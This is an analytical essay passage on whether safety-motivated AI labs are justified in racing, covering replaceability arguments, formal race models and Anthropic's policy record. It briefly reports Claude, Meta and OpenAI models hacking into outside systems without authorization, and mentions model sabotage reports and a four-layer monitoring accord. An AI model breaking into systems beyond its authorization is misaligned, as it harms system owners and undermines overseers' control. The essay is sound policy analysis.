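The labs' founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it. If so, refusing to build it would have spared them a moral compromise but protected nobody. Otherwise, they helped create the danger they cite as their reason for building.

### When "someone else will do it" is a good excuse

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who, like George, could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find this argument hard to answer. He also finds it disturbing, because someone will always take a job as a hired killer or torturer, so the same excuse could cover almost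 any crime. According to Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond defended arms sales in much this way.

Acts often make a small difference, and Glover thinks people dismiss small differences too quickly. A donor who could save one person from a famine may feel that the gift is too small to matter, yet one life matters as much in a famine as anywhere else. Other contributions are too small for anybody to notice. Glover imagines a hundred hungry bandits in a village, each stealing one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they return, but they now feel uneasy about stealing a whole lunch, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that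 when harm is a matter of degree, everyone who adds to it is responsible for a fraction of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

Taking one bean from a lunch makes it slightly smaller, but a vote that neither makes nor breaks a tie has no effect on who wins. AI development resembles both cases. Each lab's contribution to the pace of progress slightly shortens the time left for safety research, as each missing bean shrinks the lunch. A catastrophe, like a candidate's victory, either happens or doesn't, but nobody knows how much haste it would take to cause one, so each contribution adds something to the probability.

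The principle of divisibility doesn't help when someone else would do exactly the same harm, since the total harm stays the same. Glover accepts that the excuse can succeed in such a case. He isn't persuaded by the reply "What if everyone did that?" because a full description of what the scientist does has to include the substitute waiting to take his place. If everyone in that position took the job, the result would again be no worse.

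Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants probably wouldn't do. His refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thinks these considerations usually count against taking the job, but not always decisively. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have much more influence by refusing. The founders of AI labs could attract money and talented staff, so they were closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's.

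### Why a replacement is rarely exact

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures the difference a person makes by subtracting what their replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the person who would otherwise have had her job would save nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same calculation applies to harm. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A careful lab makes a similar defense when it says a less careful company would have taken its place.

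MacAskill contrasts a charity worker, who takes a job someone else would have done, with a donor, whose money pays for additional workers. A founder who raises billions of dollars for a new AI lab is more like the donor, unless the same money and researchers would have gone to existing labs anyway. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one replacement sets off a chain of others. When a new lab hires a researcher from a rival, the rival fills the vacancy, and the chain may end with someone who would otherwise have worked outside AI.

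If a lab stays out, a rival might also take a year longer to build the same model, and that year could go to safety work. Given how much Amodei thinks an extra year or two could improve safety, a lab can do serious harm by building a technology early, even if somebody would have built it eventually.

### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the formal debate about such races with a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

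1. Several teams, *n* in all, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between zero and one.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
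5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At zero, the team doesn't care who wins, and at one, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

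With μ and enmity (*e*) both equal to one, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by cutting corners. If *e* falls to one-half, the risk with three teams drops from 67 to 33 percent.

Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only the weaker teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field. With *e* at one-half and μ at five, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. Anthropic's founders did roughly the opposite when they left OpenAI to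 start a rival. OpenAI's charter promise to help a careful rival was closer to the advice. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may discourage labs from cooperating even when doing so would clearly make people safer.

This model doesn't include a careful lab, because all the teams have the same motives. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) compares that assumption with one in which every lab poses an independent risk. The choice of assumption can determine whether starting a careful lab lowers or raises the overall risk. Suppose two labs each have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a third enters with a 5 percent chance. If only the winner is dangerous and each lab is equally likely to win, the third lab lowers the overall risk from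 20 to 15 percent because it sometimes wins in place of a riskier one. If every lab can cause a disaster, the third lab raises the risk from 36 to about 39 percent.

The assumption that only the winner matters fits a future in which the first superintelligence determines everything that follows. It fits today's dangers less well, since a terrorist could get help with a biological weapon from the second-best or fifth-best model. A careful lab that wants to reduce those dangers has to change what other labs do.

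### Three labs, 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the main version, another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and whatever remains is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Otherwise, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

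Gan compares labs that choose their own speed with labs under a common rule that gives them all the same research share, set to maximize their joint payoff. A racing lab gets the full benefit of pulling ahead but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they acted together. Competition for the prize accounts for about nine-tenths of the reduction in danger that the racing lab requires.

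| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Requiring racing labs to do more safety research lowers the risk, but the labs offset part of the reduction by doing more capability research. If three racing labs must each use 25 percent of their computing power for safety, the risk falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, and the share they use for capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent. If they must also follow a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 percent.

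These results depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the model produced that share. Gan set how useful safety research is in the model using another of the group's judgments, that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and how fast computing power grows. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6 percent from all of these inputs.

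The common rule is also close to a halt. If it could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent. In Gan's lower-risk case, where racing carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, so the labs have much less to gain from coordinating. The general finding that racing labs go faster than they would jointly choose is more believable than any of the exact figures. Gan's rule counts only the labs' own gains and losses, so in the model, even companies that cared about nobody else would want to slow down a great deal if their rivals had to do the same.

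For a company deciding whether to enter, the number of labs matters most. In Gan's model, a third lab raises the risk from 53 to 75 percent, and a fourth raises it to 81. Gan divides a given amount of danger among the labs, however many there are, so this increase comes entirely from the stronger incentive to hurry. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed amount of danger, research shares could fall as rivals were added, but total risk still rose in every case tested, from one lab to five. Gan warns that the main version of the model doesn't estimate how adding an actual lab would change the danger. Its labs are also identical, so it leaves out any good a careful one might do.

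Gan's model also covers a lab that slows down alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop of 18 percentage points is only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve, but it still matters. Karnofsky expects rivals to treat a lone pause as an opportunity, which is possible in Gan's model. Rivals speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. But most of the drop in risk comes from the restrained lab's own share of the danger. Gan's figures imply that even if both rivals then raced at the highest speed the model allows, the risk would be about 68 percent, still below 75. This holds only if each lab carries a separate share of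 the danger.

### How much good an entrant has to do

Safety-motivated labs say they make their rivals more careful, but neither the original race model nor Gan's includes that effect. The simple calculation below adds it, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

Call the risk of catastrophe without the new lab *p*. The lab's entry adds *a*, both through its own models and by making others hurry. Its influence then removes a share, *s*, of the total, which leaves a risk of (1 − *s*)(*p* + *a*). (Here *s* no longer means a team's safety level.) Entry makes the world safer only if that is less than *p*, which means that

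*s* > *a*/(*p* + *a*).

Suppose the risk without the lab is 20 percent. If the lab's entry adds 2 percentage points, it has to remove more than about 9 percent of the new total to leave the world safer than if it had stayed out. If entry adds 5 points, it has to remove more than 20 percent. A lab that removed 10 percent would lower the risk very slightly in the first case, to 19.8 percent, and raise it in the second, to 22.5 percent.

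A lab can't pass this test just by being careful with its own models. If it removed all the danger it had added, including its effect on the pace of the race, the risk would only return to *p*, the level it would have been at without the lab. To do better, the lab has to reduce dangers that would have existed anyway, for instance by inventing safety methods that other companies use or by helping to bring about a law that binds them. The exception is a lab that replaces a worse one, in which case *a* could be negative.

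The threshold also falls as the background risk rises. If *p* is 60 percent and *a* is 2 points, the lab needs to remove only a little over 3 percent of the total. The more pessimistic a founder is about the other labs, the more easily she can justify joining the race, so she has a reason to be suspicious of that pessimism.

On Gan's racing figures, a third lab would have to remove about 29 percent of the total risk to justify its entry, and a fourth would have to remove 7 or 8 percent. The fourth lab's threshold is lower because the first three are already racing hard. But both *a* and *s* depend on what would have happened without the lab. If another careful company would have taken its place, the lab adds less danger than it seems to and deserves less credit for its influence.

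### Whether safety-motivated labs sped up the race

Nobody has measured *a*, and the historical evidence is thin. The strongest case for a large effect concerns OpenAI. Its founders set out to build a leading institution in 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, and gave Google a serious rival. OpenAI later trained GPT-3, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not offered the general public a chatbot. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests that Google, which was already able to build such a product, released one sooner because OpenAI had.

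OpenAI probably brought forward both large models and the public competition over them, but we can't tell from the record whether it did so by months or years. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, and growing supplies of computing power would have tempted other companies to build large models even without OpenAI.

Anthropic's early record is better. It had a working Claude before ChatGPT appeared but didn't release it to the public until March 2023, so OpenAI released its chatbot first. But Anthropic's founders had already contributed to the race through their work at OpenAI. Their departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while by taking away experience, but they used that experience to create a competitor, so the net effect on the speed of the race in 2021 could have been small.

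The company probably has a larger effect now that it is at the front because, as Amodei accepts, a leader accelerates the field. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to one way this could happen. Players in a game repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end, and falling behind drove them toward the unsafe choice. Companies have lawyers, reputations and more to lose than players in a game, so the result can't be applied to them directly. But if their executives react at all similarly, a careful lab that takes the lead may make the companies behind it less careful.

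Counting labs gives another rough indication. OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded largely out of concern about AI, are two of the three leading labs. If either had never existed, Meta or xAI might have taken its place. Meta and xAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But they might also have started later, with fewer trained people to hire and less proof that the products would sell. The evidence makes it hard to believe that *a* was zero for OpenAI or is zero for Anthropic today, but it isn't enough to estimate *a* for either.

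### A race that depends on belief

A forecast that powerful AI is coming anyway can help bring it about. Glover uses the term "spiral" for a related effect, in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When confidence in a currency falls, for example, fewer people buy it, and confidence falls further. Similarly, each founder who starts a lab because others are racing gives the next founder and the next investor more evidence of a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early account of the problem, describes how one company's cuts to safety give its competitors a reason to make their own.

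*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much can depend on companies' expectations. In its model, two firms can keep earning money from the technology they already have, and only further development adds to the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each can see at once if the other stops, but neither is sure that the other is rational. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling levels of trust, the same technology and payoffs can lead to either immediate stopping or a race to ruin, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

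Delaying a pause may make it harder to stop later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. In one pattern of behavior, firms that are level with each other pause while their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe, but race once it is far ahead. Faster safety research does not by itself rule out a race. Gan adds that in this line of research hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increased the danger. The findings probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't respond to each other, while firms that watch each other over time can reward restraint.

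Beliefs about who is racing also matter between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that many Americans believe the United States is already racing China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence," and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If they are right, American labs that justify their speed by pointing to China may strengthen the case for a Chinese effort to catch up. But outsiders can't be sure what China's government intends, and its plans could change quickly.

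Still, one company may not be able to end the race by ceasing to believe in it. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-trust case, a firm that expects its rival to continue is correct. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less," but such change is slow, and a lab that stops may lose its place long before anyone follows. A lab that doubts its rivals would stop can find out more by offering to stop if they do, on terms that outsiders can check. Amodei's September proposal that labs in democratic countries commit to common rules is a step toward such an offer.

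## Whether a leading position has bought safety

Amodei's case for leading depends on other companies and governments following a careful lab's example. By late 2026, Anthropic had enough of a record to test this, and much of that record came up in an argument on X that October.

### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, an advocacy group. Constantin reports that on October 19, after Anthropic had defended a leaked draft of an AI bill, Calvin complained that its defense avoided the main issue. Amodei replied two days later. Mowshowitz reprints Calvin's nine complaints about Anthropic and summarizes Amodei's response to each.

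| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business |
| It has signed deals for $500 billion in computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| It spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| The third RSP drops the commitment to slow or stop alone | Necessary flexibility |
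| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" puts no binding limits on internal use of models | Necessary flexibility |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained Claude's hacking, then walked this back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| It said "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| Its draft bill would override state laws and make dangerous models hard to block | Anthropic could have handled it better |

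Amodei took responsibility for the last three, though in Mowshowitz's reading he also thinks a well-run company should expect to make some mistakes. He pointed out that the four items he called ordinary business began before he called for a slowdown in September. The timing explains why they began, but the company is still spending the money and Claude is still doing the research.

He countered Calvin's list with nine decisions from the past year that he says hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Three concern public policy: its work on SB 53, California's AI safety law; an essay calling for binding regulation; and its support for chip export controls. Anthropic also turned away business by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and by standing firm in a dispute with the Pentagon. It put strict biological filters on its models and held back Mythos. The last two are its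 long public reports on its models and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Public records support several of these. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said the company had tightened its restrictions in September 2025 further than any other frontier developer, and called access to advanced chips the most significant factor that could let China close the gap. But chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so it is odd to count support for them as a sacrifice. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions involved substantial sacrifices, but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

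Even a real sacrifice is better evidence that a lab is sincere than that its strategy works. Anthropic could give away a fortune in stock without making any other lab less dangerous. To judge the race to the top, we need to know whether rivals copied Anthropic's practices, whether it improved the law, and whether holding back a model made anyone safer.

### What other companies copied

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish an RSP. Eleven others had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and GovAI reports that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. The frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

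Companies' safety policies still match dangerous abilities with safeguards, but the commitments in them have weakened. Anthropic has dropped the promise to stop, which was the part of its RSP most likely to require a sacrifice. It has also moved protection against theft by state-backed attackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the disclosures Anthropic offered in exchange. In March 2026, no other frontier company was explaining its decisions to proceed in the structured way Anthropic does in its risk reports.

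Some of the content survived. OpenAI explained its delay of Astra using the terms of its own framework, in which "critical" is the highest level of danger. Anthropic has also added a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better than its own, if the cost is comparable. If several labs made the same promise, a good safeguard at one would tend to spread to the others.

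Without Anthropic, similar frameworks would probably have appeared, but later. METR, which builds no frontier models, helped develop the idea and published its own proposal in the same month as the first RSP. Governments also wanted frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and most of the eleven did so only after that. Anthropic's influence is easier to see at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published theirs before the summit. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up the spread of these frameworks, but only scattered evidence that they have made its rivals more careful.

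The clearest case of imitation came in September 2026. In his essay on slowing down, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman called this "a great idea" within hours and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy," and Grech, writing three days later, found that neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more in its defense. Altman's promise is good evidence that a rival will publicly follow Anthropic when it has little to lose by doing so. A better test will be whether OpenAI gives the evaluators real access.

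On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

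Most of this resembles what Anthropic had been recommending, and it now covers companies that had shown much less interest. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may build more capable models, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

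The accord also had causes other than Anthropic's example. Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, some of them Anthropic's. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other people's systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The companies then agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Those failures might well have led the White House to ask for something like the accord even if no company had been campaigning for safety.

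### SB 53 and the leaked bill

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has praised this threshold for sparing smaller firms, although Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether it does.

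Anthropic took some political risk in supporting California's SB 53. The White House wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt." After the moratorium failed, the company endorsed the bill. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) quotes Sacks, then the administration's lead official on AI, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the bill and was not the reason it came out weaker, though outsiders have mainly his word for this.

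The law had powerful backers besides Anthropic. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. (Anthropic asked for changes that softened that bill, then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.) Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency from developers, which became the core of SB 53. Some version of the law would probably have passed without Anthropic. Still, when a leading developer says it can live with a rule, its competitors have a harder time telling a governor that the rule would ruin the industry. A serious lab somewhat behind the leader could have had nearly the same effect.

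SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, the one in Calvin's list, instead of submitting the RSP. As a result, SB 53, which Anthropic helped to pass, does not bind the company to some of its more demanding promises. Amodei defends the arrangement on the grounds of flexibility.

The federal draft bill is harder to reconcile with the company's stated aims. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law without enacting a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today." According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June proposals would let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration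 can ground an unsafe aircraft. Under the draft Anthropic later shared with a few congressional offices, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Calvin thinks the draft set an enormously high bar for doing so. On this point, the draft fell short of the standard Anthropic had set four months before the leak.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill against its critics, and Mowshowitz (2026) disputed his defense point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. He added that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model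 down. He defended the role of the courts because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously, but thinks officials must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward, since some AI disasters can't be undone. He also objects that the government would probably see inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab had picked.

Another of Cimino's answers shows how an early compromise can hold back later rules. Critics thought the draft's threshold for serious risk was too high. He replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. SB 53 set that threshold when AI regulation was much less popular. By October 2026, models had hacked outside companies, and Mowshowitz thought the political balance had shifted enough for Anthropic to ask for more.

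He does not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. If he is right, Congress might have been no worse off had it never heard from Anthropic. It would still have had other proposals to consider. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that in June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, the same week that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, was circulating.

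Anthropic has clearly gained influence over AI law, but influence improves the law only when a company asks for better rules than legislators would otherwise adopt. Anthropic probably did so in California. In Washington, it asked for a trade that many of its natural allies thought was bad, and its standing made the request more dangerous. Some of its influence also comes from money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, and a company could afford that donation without having the best model in the world.

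### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. They were extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and until June the company let only a small group of partners working on cyber defense use them. It gave these partners early access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could use similar models. Amodei says the company waited to widen access until it had stronger safeguards.

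"We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. That is a serious loss for a company competing to sell the best model, but Anthropic did not suffer much overall. Its valuation reached $965 billion in May, passing OpenAI's, while it was still holding Mythos back. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers kept paying premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions, and suggests that the company's caution helped it take the lead. If so, the benefits of some of the restraint on Amodei's list may have offset the losses.

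Rivals caught up quickly. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* says Anthropic planned to release Mythos once OpenAI had better public models. That is less flattering than Amodei's account, but both could be true, since a safeguard can be ready in the same month that holding the model back stops being useful.

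If Anthropic had never existed, another company would probably have built a model with similar abilities some months later, and it might have sold the model immediately. Attackers would then have gained access at about the same time as they actually did, but defenders would have had no head start. On that assumption, the head start was a benefit that only a company in the lead could have provided, because a lab that is behind can't keep an ability away from attackers who can buy it from the leader.

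How much this helped depends on how many flaws the partners fixed in those four months. The count of discovered flaws in Anthropic's public benefit report doesn't show this, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. But when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, it also told every rival that such a model was possible, which may have encouraged them to build their own sooner. Of the evidence for the race to the top, this episode connects a lab's lead to a gain in safety most directly, but nobody has measured the size of that gain.

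It also shows how briefly one company's restraint can help, because the benefit ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is much shorter than the four months it gave up for Mythos. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits would total 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would help. Amodei fairly describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step.

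### Safety from second place

According to Calvin, Anthropic said after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, but that doesn't show whether he disagrees with the idea or only regrets the wording. He himself claims only that the race to the top works better from the frontier. Anthropic made a similar argument about countries in a post about how AI might stand in 2028. The company thinks that if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power, democracies will set the rules and will then have their best chance of working with China on safety.

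Apart from the head start for defenders, the best evidence for the remark is Mythos's effect on Anthropic's standing in Washington. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical, left, woke company" and said the government would not do business with it again. After the company previewed Mythos, White House officials met with it, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic had a productive and constructive meeting with White House officials* reported that the model seemed to have brought a calmer approach from the government. The Algorithmic Bridge calls Mythos the true catalyst for the administration's change of attitude, though it also mentions Sacks's departure as AI czar and growing worry about AI in both parties. A company that was only good at safety research would probably not have got the same attention. But the officials were impressed by a dangerous ability, so Anthropic gained a hearing about the danger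 partly by adding to it. Access also didn't persuade the administration to slow AI development, since in September Trump still rejected Amodei's call to do so.

Much of the other evidence counts against the remark. When Anthropic published the RSP in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks anyway. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 two years later, investors valued it well below OpenAI. Its two clearest successes in changing what other companies must do therefore came before it was the recognized leader.

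People who don't build frontier models have also had much influence. METR helped invent the frameworks, academics shaped SB 53, and critics such as Calvin got Anthropic to promise changes to its own bill within days. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the company's early researchers did not set the example a race to the top would need.

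Outsiders do depend on the labs in some ways. METR could propose a scaling policy, but a company had to adopt one before anybody could see it work, and evaluators can only test models that companies let them use. This is a reason to want at least one careful developer close to the frontier, where its methods apply to the most capable systems and its rivals still take it seriously, but not a reason for that developer to be first. Being first mattered most with Mythos, because nobody else was selling anything like it and Anthropic could keep it from attackers.

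A lab might therefore try to stay a close second, close enough to have influence without setting the pace. This would be hard. The lead that Amodei says Anthropic gave up was only a few months, and a company that aims to be slightly behind can easily fall far behind after one bad training run or move ahead after one good one. The lab could still decide in advance what it would do with a lead it hadn't sought, such as giving defenders the first use of a dangerous model.

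## How one compromise leads to the next

Philosophers usually illustrate dirty hands with a single dramatic act, such as the order Walzer's politician gives. Demetris Tillyris objects that this picture is too static, because he thinks politicians dirty their hands constantly. On his account, dirty hands become a way of life that changes people. A leader picks up the habits the work requires and keeps them from one hard decision to the next. Walzer wanted the candidate who dealt with the ward boss to hate the deal, but a candidate who has made many such deals may hardly mind another.

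Safety-motivated labs defend their compromises one at a time, assuming that people with the same standards will judge the next one. If a compromise changes what a company treats as normal, who works there or how much money it needs, those changes should count against the compromise. Anthropic's pause pledge provides the best evidence on whether compromises cause such changes, because the company has published every version of the policy that contained the pledge.

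### The pause pledge from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It said it could imagine substantially loosening these rules only in "a situation of extreme emergency." Its example was a situation in which a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defense. Even then, it said it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

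Anthropic wrote in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom," it would not use the fact that other companies' models were also dangerous as an excuse to relax its own safeguards. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came thirteen months later. In a footnote, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also admit how dangerous AI systems were, including its own, and press the United States government to act.

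This 2024 exception covered any sufficiently careless competitor, whereas the 2023 example had been a rogue state. Anthropic's reason for loosening its rules had also changed, from helping to avert a disaster to the argument that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small," which is close to the excuse it had earlier ruled out. The company had promised to log its changes, but it left this one out of its summary of the most notable ones. It also dropped the promise about finances from its new provisions on pausing, and undertook instead to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

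By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to one of the thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

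That change was part of the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the pause pledge. Stronger measures, such as protection against theft by the best-equipped states, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, and gave up the pledge without ever having invoked the 2024 exception.

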